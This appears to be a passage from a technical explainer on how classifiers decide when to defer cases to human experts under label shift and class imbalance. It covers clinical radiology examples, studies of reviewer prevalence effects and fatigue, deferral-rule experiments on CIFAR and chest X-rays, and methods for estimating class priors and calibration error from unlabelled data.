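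Suppose a radiologist recognises 70% of sick patients and 95% of healthy ones. The radiologist is right on 82.5% of patients when half are sick and 93.75% when 5% are. For a scan with probability p of disease, the radiologist is right with probability 0.95 − 0.25p. If deferring carries a penalty of 0.1, it is better than predicting the more likely class when p is between 0.2 and 0.68.

An uncorrected system defers scans with stated probabilities between 0.2 and 0.68. But the model gives scans whose true probabilities fall in that range stated probabilities between 0.826 and 0.976. The two bands don't overlap, so the radiologist reviews only scans that don't need it, and every scan worth reviewing is automatically labeled positive. If the radiologist's mistakes don't depend on the score within a class, the uncorrected system sends 2,915 of the 10,000 cases for review, at a total cost of 1,288.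 The corrected system sends 531, at a total cost of 356. The corrected model without the radiologist would cost 405, far less than the uncorrected model with the radiologist.

### Reviewers change too

The sum for e(x) treats the expert's accuracy on each class as fixed, but psychologists have found that it changes with the prior. When targets are rare, people searching for them say "absent" more readily and miss a larger share of those present, an effect known from baggage screening and medical imaging. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a low prevalence of 1% to 30% and one near 50%.

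At low prevalence, people demanded much more evidence before saying "present", a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change reliably. The shift was larger when people got feedback on their accuracy after every trial and when the gap in prevalence was wider. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The average shift may be overestimated because smaller studies reported bigger effects.

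A radiologist who requires stronger evidence before calling a scan positive recognises fewer sick patients and more healthy ones. If the threshold rose by half a standard deviation of the evidence, the share of sick patients recognised would fall from 70% to 51%, and the share of healthy patients recognised would rise from 95% to 98%. Overall accuracy would improve at a prevalence of 5%, but on a scan that is equally likely to be positive or negative, where a reviewer is most useful, the chance of a right answer would drop from 82.5% to about 75%.

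Reviewers see the prevalence among the cases the system defers, not the clinic's prevalence. In the 10,000 cases with a perfect reviewer, 30% of the deferred cases are positive under the corrected rule and only 5% under the uncorrected one. If reviewers behave like the people in these experiments, the uncorrected rule wastes their time and also leads them to expect negative cases.

Whether that happens in a clinic may depend on feedback. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) showed 21 medical professionals, most of them laboratory technologists, images of white blood cells and asked whether each was a blast cell, a possible sign of leukaemia. Partway through, the share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20%. Professionals who were told after each image whether they were right became more reluctant to say "blast", though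 less so than novices did. Without feedback, neither professionals nor novices changed how readily they said "blast". The professionals who started without feedback were already reluctant to say it at 50%, perhaps because their daily work had taught them that blast cells are rare. Clinicians seldom get immediate feedback, so a reviewer may keep the standard of a previous workplace long after the prevalence has changed.

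Experts also drift for reasons unrelated to prevalence. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their accuracy on healthy patients fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. That drop alone lowers overall accuracy by 5.5 percentage points when half the patients are healthy and by 10.5 points when 95% are.

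Mou and colleagues make e(x) depend on time and leave the rest of the optimal rule alone. One version of their system learns a separate deferral score for each position in a working session. Another uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from case to case and takes in whether the expert was right on earlier deferred cases. They tested both with simulated experts against a standard system that ignores time:

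| Task and expert | Measure | Standard system | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, annotator with a late collapse in accuracy | Accuracy | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10, a steadier annotator | Accuracy | 93.9% | 94.8% |
| Chest X-rays, general radiology | AUC | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Chest X-rays, emergency department | AUC | 0.774 | 0.806 |
| Hate speech, steady decline | Accuracy | 90.7% | 92.1% |

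The X-ray gains are probably larger than a hospital would see, since the researchers amplified the drift to tell the methods apart. The CIFAR-10 results are more realistic because the accuracy curves came from real annotators. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed those annotators' actual answers, although each annotator had given only 200. Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern of the session. Withholding all feedback lowered performance by at most 0.36 points.

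A system like this can measure the expert's accuracy only on cases it defers, so if it rarely defers, it cannot detect when a tired expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to check. They also assume that the relation between inputs and labels never changes, which keeps m(x) correct. Under label skew, m(x) and the estimate of the expert's accuracy would both be wrong at once, and their experiments don't cover that.

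### How much the rejector has to know

The *rejector* is the component that decides whether the model or the expert answers. Nalisnick and colleagues study how well calibrated it has to be. Any predictor sorts inputs into groups that it treats alike, and it is calibrated for those groups if the probability it gives each group matches the average outcome in that group. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a rejector calibrated in this way makes the best decisions exactly when its groups separate the inputs on which the expert does better from those on which the model does better.

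Overall calibration is therefore not enough for deferral. Suppose the clinic's rejector estimates that the radiologist is right 93.75% of the time on every scan, which is correct on average. For a scan with a true 85% probability of disease, the radiologist is right 74% of the time and the model 85%. If deferring carries no penalty, the rejector sends the scan to the radiologist because 93.75% is higher than 85%, and expected accuracy on that scan falls by 11 points. Nalisnick and colleagues recommend giving the rejector the model's own probabilities as an input, so that it divides scans into groups at least as fine as the model's.

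Using fine groups doesn't protect a rejector from label shift, because the correct value within each group changes. A rejector trained on the balanced data learns that, for scans with a stated probability of 0.9, the radiologist is right 72.5% of the time and the model 90%. In use, the radiologist is right on 87% of these scans and the model on 32%. The rejector therefore leaves them to the model, although the radiologist is 55 percentage points more likely to be right.

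Deferral would face another obstacle even if every probability were correct. Experts often have information the system lacks, such as a patient's history, and the rejector can only use the expert's average accuracy over that hidden information. Suppose the model is right on 80% of some group of scans. For half of them, an old scan is available for comparison, and the radiologist is right on 95% of those and 60% of the others. The radiologist's average is 77.5%, so the rejector never defers these scans, although deferring the half with old scans would raise accuracy to 87.5%. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest combining the two answers instead of choosing between them. Their analysis assumes that the human and the model are both calibrated for some grouping. They tested combining on real human answers, but did not test their deferral results.

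Combining the model's probability with the expert's judgment reintroduces the error from label shift, because the usual method multiplies the model's odds by the strength of the expert's evidence. When the radiologist calls a scan negative, the odds of disease fall by a factor of 0.95 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.2. If the model gave the scan a 90% probability of disease, the combined probability is 74%, and the system overrules the radiologist. With the corrected prior, the combined probability is 13%.

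## Experiments on deferral after skewed training

The worked examples assumed a model whose probabilities are exactly right on its training distribution, so experiments are needed to measure how much a deferral rule loses in practice. Jitkrittum and colleagues found that a learned deferral rule outperformed a confidence-based cascade after skewed training. Their experimental design leaves at least three possible explanations for the gain.

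### When the small model's confidence is enough

A confidence rule uses only the small model, whereas the optimal rule compares both models' chances of being right. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that the two rules perform equally well if they rank the inputs in the same order, which happens, for example, when the large model is equally accurate on every input. To check this, they paired a tiny network for handwritten digits with a far more accurate one, and the confidence rule performed about as well as the learned rules.

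The best order for deferring images can change when the large model's accuracy varies between them. Suppose the small model is right on 50% of one group of images and the large model on 95%, while on a second group they are right on 40% and 45%. The confidence rule defers the second group first and gains 5 percentage points, although deferring the first group would gain 45.

Besides distribution shift, the paper describes two situations in which the confidence rule wastes deferrals. In one, the large model is a specialist, trained on all the dog images in ImageNet but only a few percent of the rest, and the confidence rule sent it too many images of other things. In the other, the researchers gave random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 CIFAR-100 classes, and the confidence rule deferred many images from these classes to a large model that did no better on them. A learned rule could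 leave such images with the small model and defer others instead.

### The skewed CIFAR-100 test

To study distribution shift, Jitkrittum and colleagues removed images from the CIFAR-100 training set, leaving 500 in each head class and 50 in each tail class. The test set had the same number of images from each of the 100 classes. They trained both a small image network, the 8-layer ResNet-8, and a large one, the 56-layer ResNet-56, on the skewed data.

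| Head classes | Training images | Tail share in training | Tail share at test | Class weight, head | Class weight, tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50,000 | 0% | 0% | 1 | – |
| 50 | 27,500 | 9% | 50% | 0.55 | 5.5 |
| 25 | 16,250 | 23% | 75% | 0.325 | 3.25 |

In both skewed versions, the correct odds of a tail class against a head class on the test data are ten times the odds from a model that learned the training probabilities perfectly. The version with 25 head classes is harder mainly because more of its test images come from tail classes.

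The learned rule, which the paper calls Diff-01, works in four steps:

1. Run both models on 5,000 labelled images that neither model trained on.
2. Give each image a target of +1 if only the large model is right, −1 if only the small model is right, and 0 otherwise.
3. Train a third, very small network to predict the target from the small model's output.
4. In use, run the small model and the third network, and defer the images with the highest predicted targets.

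Averaged over similar images, the target equals the large model's accuracy minus the small model's, which the optimal rule requires. The large model runs only on deferred images, so the cascade still saves computation. The third network can overfit even though its hidden layers have only 64 and 16 units. In the dog experiment, when the large model was trained on 8% of the non-dog images, Diff-01 did well on its own training data but failed to generalise.

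The experiments also included two variants. Diff-Prob replaces whether each model is right or wrong with the probability it gives the true class. MaxProb predicts the large model's confidence and needs no labels.

The paper plots accuracy against the share of images deferred. The learned rules gained little or nothing over the confidence rule with 100 head classes, but clearly outperformed it with 50 and 25, and Diff-01 gained the most. Jitkrittum and colleagues explain that ResNet-56 does better on tail classes, and that Diff-01 detects this and defers tail images.

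### Three explanations for the gain

The paper's explanation is plausible, but label shift also makes the small model's confidence wrong, and correcting that would produce a gain too. Two invented test sets show the difference between these explanations. In each, the images are split evenly between two groups, and the system's budget lets it defer half of them.

In the first set, the small model's confidence doesn't match its accuracy. When it answers with a head class, its confidence is 60% but it is right on 45% of the images, and the large model is right on 75%. When it answers with a tail class, its confidence is 40% but it is right on 75% of the images, and the large model is right on 80%. In the second set, the small model's confidence matches its accuracy, at 50% for one group and 60% for the other, while the large model is right on 55% and 85%.

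| What is wrong | Accuracy, stated confidence | Accuracy, corrected confidence | Accuracy, learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The small model's confidence | 62.5% | 75% | 75% |
| The large model's accuracy is uneven | 57.5% | 57.5% | 67.5% |

The learned rule beats stated confidence in both cases, so the published comparison can't distinguish these causes. A curve for confidence corrected with class weights would help, because the change of prior could not explain any advantage the learned rule still had. Jitkrittum and colleagues compared their rules with random deferral and with uncorrected confidence and entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are). They plotted how well the small model's confidence predicts that the large model will be right and the small model wrong, but only for ordinary ImageNet models and the dog specialist.

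The learned network probably can't fully correct the small model's confidence, because its inputs are only that model's entropy, ten highest probabilities and predicted class. For example, with 25 head classes, the small model might give an image 60% for a head class, 30% for a tail class and 10% for other head classes. Correction lowers the first head class's probability to 16%. Another image might get the same predicted class and probabilities, but with a head class as the runner-up, so correction leaves the top class at 60%. The network receives identical inputs for both images, so it has to score them alike. It can learn that head-class predictions are too confident on average, but it can't tell which ones are.

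The remaining explanation is the class mix of the 5,000 held-out images, which the paper doesn't report. Suppose the small model gives the same head-class answer to every image in a group. In skewed data, 90% of those images belong to that class and 10% to a tail class. If the large model is right on 95% of the head images and 50% of the tail images, the average target is 0.9 × (−0.05) + 0.1 × 0.5, or about half a point, so there is almost no reason to defer. On balanced data the odds of the tail class are ten times higher, so 53% of the group are tail images and the average target is 24 points. A rule trained on skewed held-out data would miss nearly all of that gain from deferring.

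The held-out set is more likely to be balanced. CIFAR-100 has exactly 500 training images per class, and a head class already uses all of them, so if the counts are exact, the held-out images would have to come from the balanced test data. But the counts may be nominal. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) followed the 2023 design and held out 50 training images of every class. They also give 500 as the size of a head class, although only 450 images would have remained.

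If the 2023 set was also balanced, then with 25 head classes it had 3,750 tail images, the same number the two models saw in training. A developer who had those images could have doubled the tail training data or used them to recalibrate the small model. The confidence rule did not benefit from them. The comparison would then partly measure how much 5,000 labels from the test distribution help. Developers with skewed data often don't have such labels, as Chen and Su's difficulties with held-out data showed.

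### Newer losses for learning the deferral step

Soen and colleagues reran the version with 25 head classes as one test of a different way to learn deferral. They ask which inputs each model would do best on. For a fixed model, the *ideal distribution* is a reweighting of the data that favours inputs on which the model's loss is low, with a penalty for moving too far from the real data. With the usual penalty, the weight of a labelled example is

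exp(−loss ÷ γ)

where γ sets how far the reweighting may go. The small and large models each have an ideal distribution. An input that is much more common under the large model's distribution than under the small model's should go to the large model. Estimating this ratio of densities directly would require running the large model on every input, so the researchers train a small scorer to do it. For an example with weight a for the small model and b for the large one, the scorer s minimises

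a (s − 1)² + b (s + 1)²

Averaged over similar inputs, the best score is (a − b) ÷ (a + b), and the system defers inputs with low scores. If the loss counts only right and wrong answers, a and b approach the two models' accuracies as γ approaches zero. In this limit, the score is the accuracy difference that Diff-01 estimates, divided by the sum of the accuracies.

That division can change the order of deferral. Suppose the small and large models are right on 10% and 30% of one group and on 60% and 90% of another. The density-ratio rule scores the groups −0.5 and −0.2, so it defers the first group first. Diff-01 defers the second group first because deferral raises accuracy there by 30 points instead of 20, and this order gives better overall accuracy under a fixed budget. Both models are often wrong on tail images, so the two orders may well differ there.

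That could help explain why Diff-01 beat the new losses on long-tailed CIFAR-100, although the experiments used a γ of 0.5 and other measures of loss. The new losses beat the confidence rule there, and they performed more consistently across all the experiments. Diff-01 failed badly on images of colon tissue with a large model that had seen only a fifth of the training images for most classes, which Soen and colleagues link to its tendency to overfit.

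The rerun supports the finding that learned rules beat confidence after skewed training. The reason remains unclear because the rerun again has no curve for corrected confidence, and its scorers learned from balanced data like the test set. The researchers warn that performance could drop noticeably if the scorer's data came from a different distribution. Labels may contribute to the advantage, since the rule that predicts the large model's confidence without using them did significantly worse than the new losses on the long-tailed data.

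*Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies imbalance among the experts, not the label skew its title might suggest. When one model is the best choice for most inputs, a learned router tends to send nearly everything to that model and overlook specialists. The paper treats the choice of expert as a classification problem in which each expert is a class, and a cheaper, more accurate expert gets a higher probability. If three experts have costs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 on an input, their rewards are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, and their probabilities are 53%, 41% and 6%.

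In deferral, an expert that is seldom the best choice is a tail class. Cortes and colleagues address this without resampling by giving each expert its own *margin*, the amount by which its score must beat the others before the loss reaches zero. They report clear improvements on four image data sets and on routing questions among language models. Diff-01 can have the same problem, because few of its targets are +1 if the large model is rarely right where the small one is wrong. But Cortes and colleagues note that the best expert need not depend on the class label, so their method does not correct for a changed class prior.

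### Counting every class equally

In the CIFAR-100 experiments, the balanced test set made all classes count equally. A system may also have to serve all classes equally while its inputs stay skewed, and it then needs a different rule. Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Reject Meets Long-Tail Learning*, study this case. Their training and test data have the same long tail, so the class priors don't change and Chow's rule gets the right probabilities. What changes is the objective. They divide the classes into groups, here head and tail, and minimise

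average over groups of (share of answered cases in the group that are wrong) + c × share of all cases deferred

This average is the *balanced error*. Each group's error rate is its number of mistakes divided by its number of answered cases, so the weight of a mistake depends on what the system defers. Suppose 900 of 1,000 cases belong to head classes and 100 to tail classes. If the system answers everything, a tail mistake weighs 9 times as much as a head mistake. If it answers 800 head cases and 50 tail cases, a tail mistake weighs 16 times as much.

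Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the best classifier divides each class probability by a weight α for its group and picks the largest result. For each group, α is the number of groups times the share of all cases that are answered and belong to that group, so here it is 1.6 for the head and 0.1 for the tail. The best system defers when

largest p(y|x) ÷ α(y) < Σ [1 ÷ α(y) − μ(y)] p(y|x) − c

The sum runs over all classes, and each group has its own μ. The theorem leaves μ as an unknown constant, but we can interpret it using the objective. Answering one more case lowers a group's error rate if that answer is more likely to be right than the group's average answer, and raises it otherwise. So at the optimum, μ is the group's error rate divided by α.

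A simpler option is to train the model with a balanced loss, such as the logit-adjusted loss, and then apply Chow's rule. Narasimhan and colleagues show that this is still not optimal, because it amounts to applying Chow's rule to probabilities corrected for a balanced test set. Inputs typical of the tail would be more common in such a set, so deferring them would add more to the total deferral cost. But in a skewed stream, every deferral has the same cost c.

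Two cases show how the three rules differ. Suppose c is 0.15 and the system's current error rates are 10% on the head and 30% on the tail.

| Class probabilities | Chow's rule | Chow's rule after balanced training | Optimal rule for balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% head class A, 10% tail class B | Answers A | Defers | Defers |
| 70% head class A, 30% head class C | Defers | Defers | Answers A |

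Under Chow's rule, the model answers the first case because its 90% confidence exceeds the 85% threshold, although a 10% chance of a tail mistake is serious here. It defers the second case, where only head classes are plausible and a mistake matters little.

α and μ are not known in advance, so Narasimhan and colleagues search over a few values of μ on held-out labelled data and update α repeatedly until it matches the share of cases answered. They call this a plug-in method, and it does not require retraining the model. They tested it on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and on iNaturalist, a set of photographs of 8,143 species. Tail classes, those with 20 or fewer training images, made up 3%, 2% and 12% of the data respectively. The table gives the area under the curve of error against the share of cases deferred, so lower is better. Worst-group error is the higher of the head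 and tail error rates.

| Method | CIFAR-100, balanced error | CIFAR-100, worst-group error | ImageNet, balanced error | iNaturalist, balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | 0.509 | 0.883 | 0.409 | 0.131 |
| Chow's rule, balanced training | 0.359 | 0.570 | 0.213 | 0.111 |
| Chow's rule, training for the worst group | 0.325 | 0.333 | 0.197 | 0.110 |
| Plug-in for balanced error | 0.292 | 0.416 | 0.205 | 0.108 |
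| Plug-in for worst-group error | 0.287 | 0.321 | 0.198 | 0.108 |

Balanced training alone gave about 70% of the plug-in method's improvement in balanced error on CIFAR-100 and about 95% on ImageNet. The theoretical flaw in applying Chow's rule after balanced training therefore made little difference on the larger data sets. The plug-in method's main practical advantage is that it works on an already trained model. However, plain Chow's rule had the lowest ordinary error, which counts each case equally.

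### Which classes fill the deferred pile

A rule built for balanced error deliberately changes which classes reach the reviewer, but other rules can do so unintentionally. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) measured this for three deferral systems in *Too Much of the Same*. Selective Prediction defers the cases with the lowest confidence. Compare Confidence also models human error and defers based on the difference between the classifier's confidence and the human's expected accuracy. Realizable Surrogate trains the classifier and the deferral score together.

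The first experiment used chest X-rays with their natural imbalance. Pneumothorax (air around the lung), the positive class, appeared in 3.21% of the training images. When the systems deferred about 10% of all cases, they deferred 38.1% to 48.3% of the pneumothorax cases. If pneumothorax is equally rare at test time, it makes up 12% to 16% of the deferred cases. This is four to five times its share of all cases, but most deferred patients still don't have it.

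They then removed some of the training examples of one class from each of three other data sets, retrained everything and again deferred 10% of cases. The data sets were galaxy images with two classes, tweets sorted into hate speech, offensive language or neither, and CIFAR-10 images with human labels. The table shows that class's share of the deferred cases before any examples were removed and after the largest removal.

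| Data set | Selective Prediction | Compare Confidence | Realizable Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | 53% → 91% | 46% → 67% | 51% → 90% |
| Tweets | 47% → 92% | 50% → 90% | 47% → 93% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7% → 27% | 7% → 33% | 6% → 30% |

### Is deferring a rare class more often a fault?

Pesenti and colleagues describe the pattern as a sampling bias, but on the X-rays it may be the result of a good rule. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases with 5% positive, the corrected rule deferred 68% of the positive cases and 8% of the negative ones. Its probabilities were exactly right, and it deferred a higher share of the positives because a rare class supplies a large share of the ambiguous cases and few of the clear ones. The uncorrected rule deferred 52% of each class, and those equal rates were a symptom of its fault. On the X-rays, Selective Prediction deferred 48% of the pneumothorax cases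 and, by the same arithmetic, about 9% of the others, a pattern much like the corrected rule's.

The thinned classes are different because the researchers created the skew by changing the training data. Suppose they cut one of two classes to a tenth of its size, so that the model's odds for it are ten times too low, and the model answers only when its confidence is above 90%. If an image has a true 95% chance of belonging to the thinned class, the model gives it 66% and defers, although it would have answered with the correct probability. If the true chance is 50%, the model gives it 9% and confidently assigns the image to the other class. The reviewer therefore gets clear images of the thinned class while the model labels ambiguous ones, so in this case, deferred images that come mostly from one class are a sign of wrong probabilities.

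Some of the extra deferral is justified, because a model that has seen fewer examples of a class recognises it less well. Diff-01's gains on CIFAR-100 may come partly from deferring such images. A developer can separate this effect from that of the changed prior by correcting the probabilities for the prior and counting how many cases of the class the system still defers. Someone who wants to minimise balanced error also has a good reason to have a person check possible tail cases that Chow's rule would answer.

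### Reviewers facing a one-sided pile

Deferring mostly one class could make the reviewer worse, even when the concentration is justified. Pesenti and colleagues recruited people online to sort 150 galaxy images as smooth or non-smooth, and kept the 226 who had not repeatedly left the browser tab. The researchers took the images from those that Realizable Surrogate had deferred, after removing unclear ones. Smooth galaxies made up 10%, 50% or 90% of a participant's images, and nobody received feedback.

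Participants were right on 75% of images in the balanced condition, and on 65% and 66% in the two skewed conditions. They did worse on whichever class was common. On smooth galaxies, accuracy was 62% when 90% of the images were smooth, 72% in the balanced condition and 79% when 10% were smooth. In Caruso and colleagues' review, people instead missed the rare class, though less so without feedback.

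Pesenti and colleagues suggest a *test-taker's effect*, in which people expect the answers to be roughly balanced and start doubting themselves when they aren't. The averages fit this idea, since participants called about 57% of the images smooth when 90% were, and about 40% when 10% were. Their answers were much closer to an even split than the true proportions were.

The direct evidence for the effect is weaker. In both one-sided conditions, participants who switched answers after a long run of identical ones were right less often than those who switched after a short run. But in a one-sided set, most long runs consist of the common answer, so a switch after one is usually to the rare answer, which is more likely to be wrong whatever the person expects. The participants also had no expertise and no experience of the usual mix, whereas a radiologist who knows that pneumothorax is rare would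 start from different expectations.

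## Correcting probabilities without test labels

In the clinic examples, we corrected the model's probabilities using the true prior of 5%. A clinic that has just started using a classifier may have only unlabeled scans and the model's outputs for them. Under label shift, it can still estimate the prior from those outputs, because their distribution within each class stays the same and only a change in the class mix can change how often each output occurs overall.

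### Matching the confusion matrix

A *confusion matrix* records how often a model predicts each class for cases of each true class. The cruder classifier, which scores every scan 90% or 10%, is right on 90% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones. The clinic can measure these rates on labelled held-out data from the training distribution, and label shift doesn't change them. Suppose the model flags 140 of 1,000 new patients as positive. If a share π of them is sick, then

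0.14 = 0.9 π + 0.1 (1 − π)

so π is 0.04 ÷ 0.8, or 5%. Counting the flagged patients would have given 14%.

With more classes there is one equation for each predicted class. Let C(i, j) be the share of held-out cases that belong to class j and get the prediction i, and u(i) the share of test cases that get the prediction i. Then

u(i) = Σ C(i, j) w(j), summing over all classes j

and solving the equations gives the class weights. For the clinic they are 0.14 = 0.45 w(+) + 0.05 w(−) and 0.86 = 0.05 w(+) + 0.45 w(−), with the solution 0.1 and 1.9. Lipton and colleagues popularised this method in machine learning. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, traces it to earlier work on *quantification*, the task of estimating class shares, where its name is "adjusted classify and count".

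The method uses only predicted classes, so it works even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, but the model must be able to tell the classes apart. With 1,000 patients, chance typically moves the cruder classifier's estimate by about 1.2 percentage points. A classifier that flags 60% of sick patients and 40% of healthy ones would have a typical error of nearly 8 points, because the formula divides by the difference between those two rates, which is 0.2 instead of 0.8. On average it would flag 410 of the 1,000 patients, but if it happens to flag 390, the estimated prior is −5%. Lipton and colleagues' method sets negative weights to zero, and a later variant called RLLS limits the noise by pulling all weights towards 1.

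If the two rates were equal, the equation would have no unique solution. The same happens with three classes when the model's predictions for class C are distributed like an even mix of its predictions for A and B, because a test set containing only C would then produce the same distribution of predictions as one split evenly between A and B. A unique solution requires the confusion matrix to be invertible.

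### Alternating between correction and averaging

The expectation-maximisation (EM) method of Saerens and colleagues uses the model's probabilities instead of its predicted classes. It starts from the training prior and repeats two steps. It corrects every probability for the current estimate of the prior, using the Bayes formula, and then takes the average corrected probability as the new estimate. For the 1,000 patients, 140 of whom score 90%, the rounds are:

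| Round | Prior used | Corrected 90% score | Corrected 10% score | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 10% | 21.2% |
| 2 | 21.2% | 70.8% | 2.9% | 12.4% |
| 3 | 12.4% | 56.0% | 1.5% | 9.2% |
| 10 | 5.4% | 34.1% | 0.6% | 5.3% |
| Limit | 5% | 32.1% | 0.6% | 5% |

The first average is too high because the model's probabilities still reflect the training prior of 50%. Each correction lowers those probabilities, which lowers the next average, until the average equals the prior used to compute it.

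That end point is the prior under which the observed inputs are most likely. For a candidate set of weights, the test frequency of an input x is p(x) times Σ w(k) p(k|x), so the method maximises

Σ ln [Σ w(k) p(k|x)]

where the outer sum runs over the test inputs and the inner one over the classes. Alexandari and colleagues prove that this function is concave, so the method can't get stuck on a lower peak and any standard optimiser would do as well. The method needs no retraining, and its running time depends on the number of cases and classes, not on the size of the inputs.

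### Why EM needs calibrated training probabilities

Suppose the cruder classifier flags the same patients but is overconfident, outputting 95% and 5% where it should output 90% and 10%. The confusion-matrix estimate of prevalence is still 5%, but the EM estimate is now 10%. If the classifier is instead underconfident and outputs 85% and 15%, the EM estimate is zero, because if those probabilities were correct, the classifier would flag more than 140 patients even in a population with no disease.

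Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, derive the size of this error for a classifier with two possible outputs and a balanced training set. Write q for the test prior, a for the classifier's accuracy and c for its stated confidence. In terms of the prior, their result is

error = |1 − 2q| × |a − c| ÷ |1 − 2c|

For the overconfident classifier, this is 0.9 × 0.05 ÷ 0.9, or 5 percentage points. The error grows with the miscalibration and as the test prior moves away from 50%. Garg and colleagues prove that EM finds the right weights, given enough data, if the confusion matrix is invertible and the model is calibrated on the training distribution. With several classes, the probabilities have to be calibrated jointly, not just class by class.

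EM averages the predicted probabilities, so it benefits from the per-class constants that bias-corrected calibration adds to temperature scaling. Alexandari and colleagues calibrated their models this way on held-out training data and then ran EM. On handwritten digits, small photographs and retinal scans, the combination beat both the confusion-matrix method and RLLS. Without good calibration, EM did worse than the confusion-matrix method.

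They also set the training prior, which EM starts from and divides by, to the model's average probability for each class. Suppose half of the held-out patients are sick but the model's average probability of disease is 55%. Given new patients from the same distribution, EM with a training prior of 50% would compute an average of 55% and estimate a shift that hasn't happened. With a training prior of 55%, the first average matches the prior and EM stops. Bhat and colleagues used the same average as their effective prior for long-tailed images, but Alexandari and colleagues compute it on held-out data to avoid the effects of overfitting.

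The confusion-matrix method does not need calibration because the matrix acts as a crude calibrator. It treats every case with the same predicted class alike, so a scan that scores 55% counts as much as one that scores 99%. When Garg and colleagues gave EM similarly coarse probabilities, it did about as well as the confusion-matrix method. With finer calibration, EM's mean squared error was 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the size of the shift. EM's advantage therefore comes from the detail in the probabilities, so a developer who can't calibrate them well has less reason to prefer it.

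### Weighted binning

A developer with labelled held-out data can also correct the model's miscalibration and the change of prior together. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, sort the held-out cases into bins by the model's probabilities and record the share of each class in each bin. They then apply the Bayes formula to those shares instead of to the model's probabilities. In the overconfident classifier's 95% bin, 90% of cases are positive, so the correction gives the right probability for the clinic, 32%.

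The method was tested on artificial data with two classes, where class 1 made up half the training data and 80% of the test data. The class weights are 0.4 for class 0 and 1.6 for class 1, so a bin split evenly in training should be 80% class 1 in the test data. For a simple linear classifier, the reliability curve was almost on the diagonal with weighted binning and well off it without weights. Using weights estimated from unlabelled test data instead of the true weights made almost no difference.

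They also prove a limit on the remaining error. In any bin, the sum of the errors over the classes is at most

2κ × (the same sum on the training distribution) + 2 × (largest error in a weight) ÷ (smallest weight)

where κ is the largest weight divided by the smallest. In their example κ is 4, and in the clinic it is 19, about the factor by which the clinic's correction magnifies small errors in probabilities close to 1.

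Using too few bins lumps different cases together, while using too many leaves too few cases in each bin for reliable shares. Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, show that for two classes the best number of bins grows with the cube root of the sample size, so eight times as much data calls for only twice as many bins. For a developer with a few labelled test cases, their method recalibrates on plentiful training-distribution data and uses the test labels only to estimate the class weights. Cutting the mean squared error to a hundredth then takes about 100 times as many test labels, compared with about 1,000 times as many when recalibrating from scratch on test labels.

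Another option avoids estimating the prior. A *prediction set* lists the classes that a case may belong to, with a guarantee that it contains the true class in, say, 90% of cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that if developers set the cutoff separately for each class, the guarantee holds within every class and therefore for any class mix, though the sets tend to be larger. With two classes, a system could defer whenever the set contains both. But a deferral rule needs a limit on how often each answer is wrong, which this guarantee doesn't provide. The cruder classifier already predicts the correct class for 90% of sick and 90% of healthy patients, so it could satisfy the guarantee without deferring anyone, and 68% of its positive answers in the clinic would be wrong.

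### Measuring calibration error without labels

The same reasoning can estimate how badly calibrated a model is on unlabelled data. *LaSCal* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2024) does this bin by bin. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 held-out patients from the balanced training distribution, including 450 sick patients to whom the model gives a 90% chance of disease. The class weight for disease is 0.1, so among 1,000 new patients the clinic should expect 45 sick ones with that score. It sees 140 patients with that score, so about 32% of them should be sick, not 90%. Averaging such gaps over all bins gives a class-wise calibration error of 0.16, which matches the error calculated from the true labels.

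They checked the estimate on images of lymph node tissue. The training data had five tumour-free images for each image with a tumour, and the test mix varied up to four images with a tumour for each tumour-free one. The estimated error stayed close to the true error throughout. The method needed about 4,000 cases to be accurate, and with 1,000 it overestimated the error.

LaSCal then chooses the temperature that minimises the estimated error. The table gives the class-wise calibration error on balanced test sets, multiplied by 100, summed over the classes and averaged over four models. The CIFAR networks learned from data in which the largest class had ten times as many images as the smallest. The Amazon models predict star ratings from reviews, and the iWildCam models identify animals in camera-trap photographs.

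| Data | Uncalibrated | Temperature fitted on training distribution | EM with bias-corrected calibration | LaSCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.62 | 4.88 | 4.39 | 4.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.47 | 28.54 | 26.43 | 5.87 |
| Amazon | 19.19 | 6.10 | 3.05 | 3.38 |
| iWildCam | 19.36 | 17.33 | 19.31 | 14.71 |

LaSCal had a lower average error than Chen and Su's method on all four data sets, but it clearly beat every competitor only on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 result may be less impressive than it looks. Popordanoska and colleagues noticed that LaSCal's temperature there was considerably higher than those of related methods, and they suspect the optimisation process caused this. A very high temperature pushes every class probability towards 1%. On a balanced test set, such predictions have almost no class-wise error but are useless, like those of the barely trained networks in Sarkar's experiment.

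The comparison with EM may also be unfair. They describe EM as calibrating on the training distribution, which suggests they did not multiply its test probabilities by the class weights.

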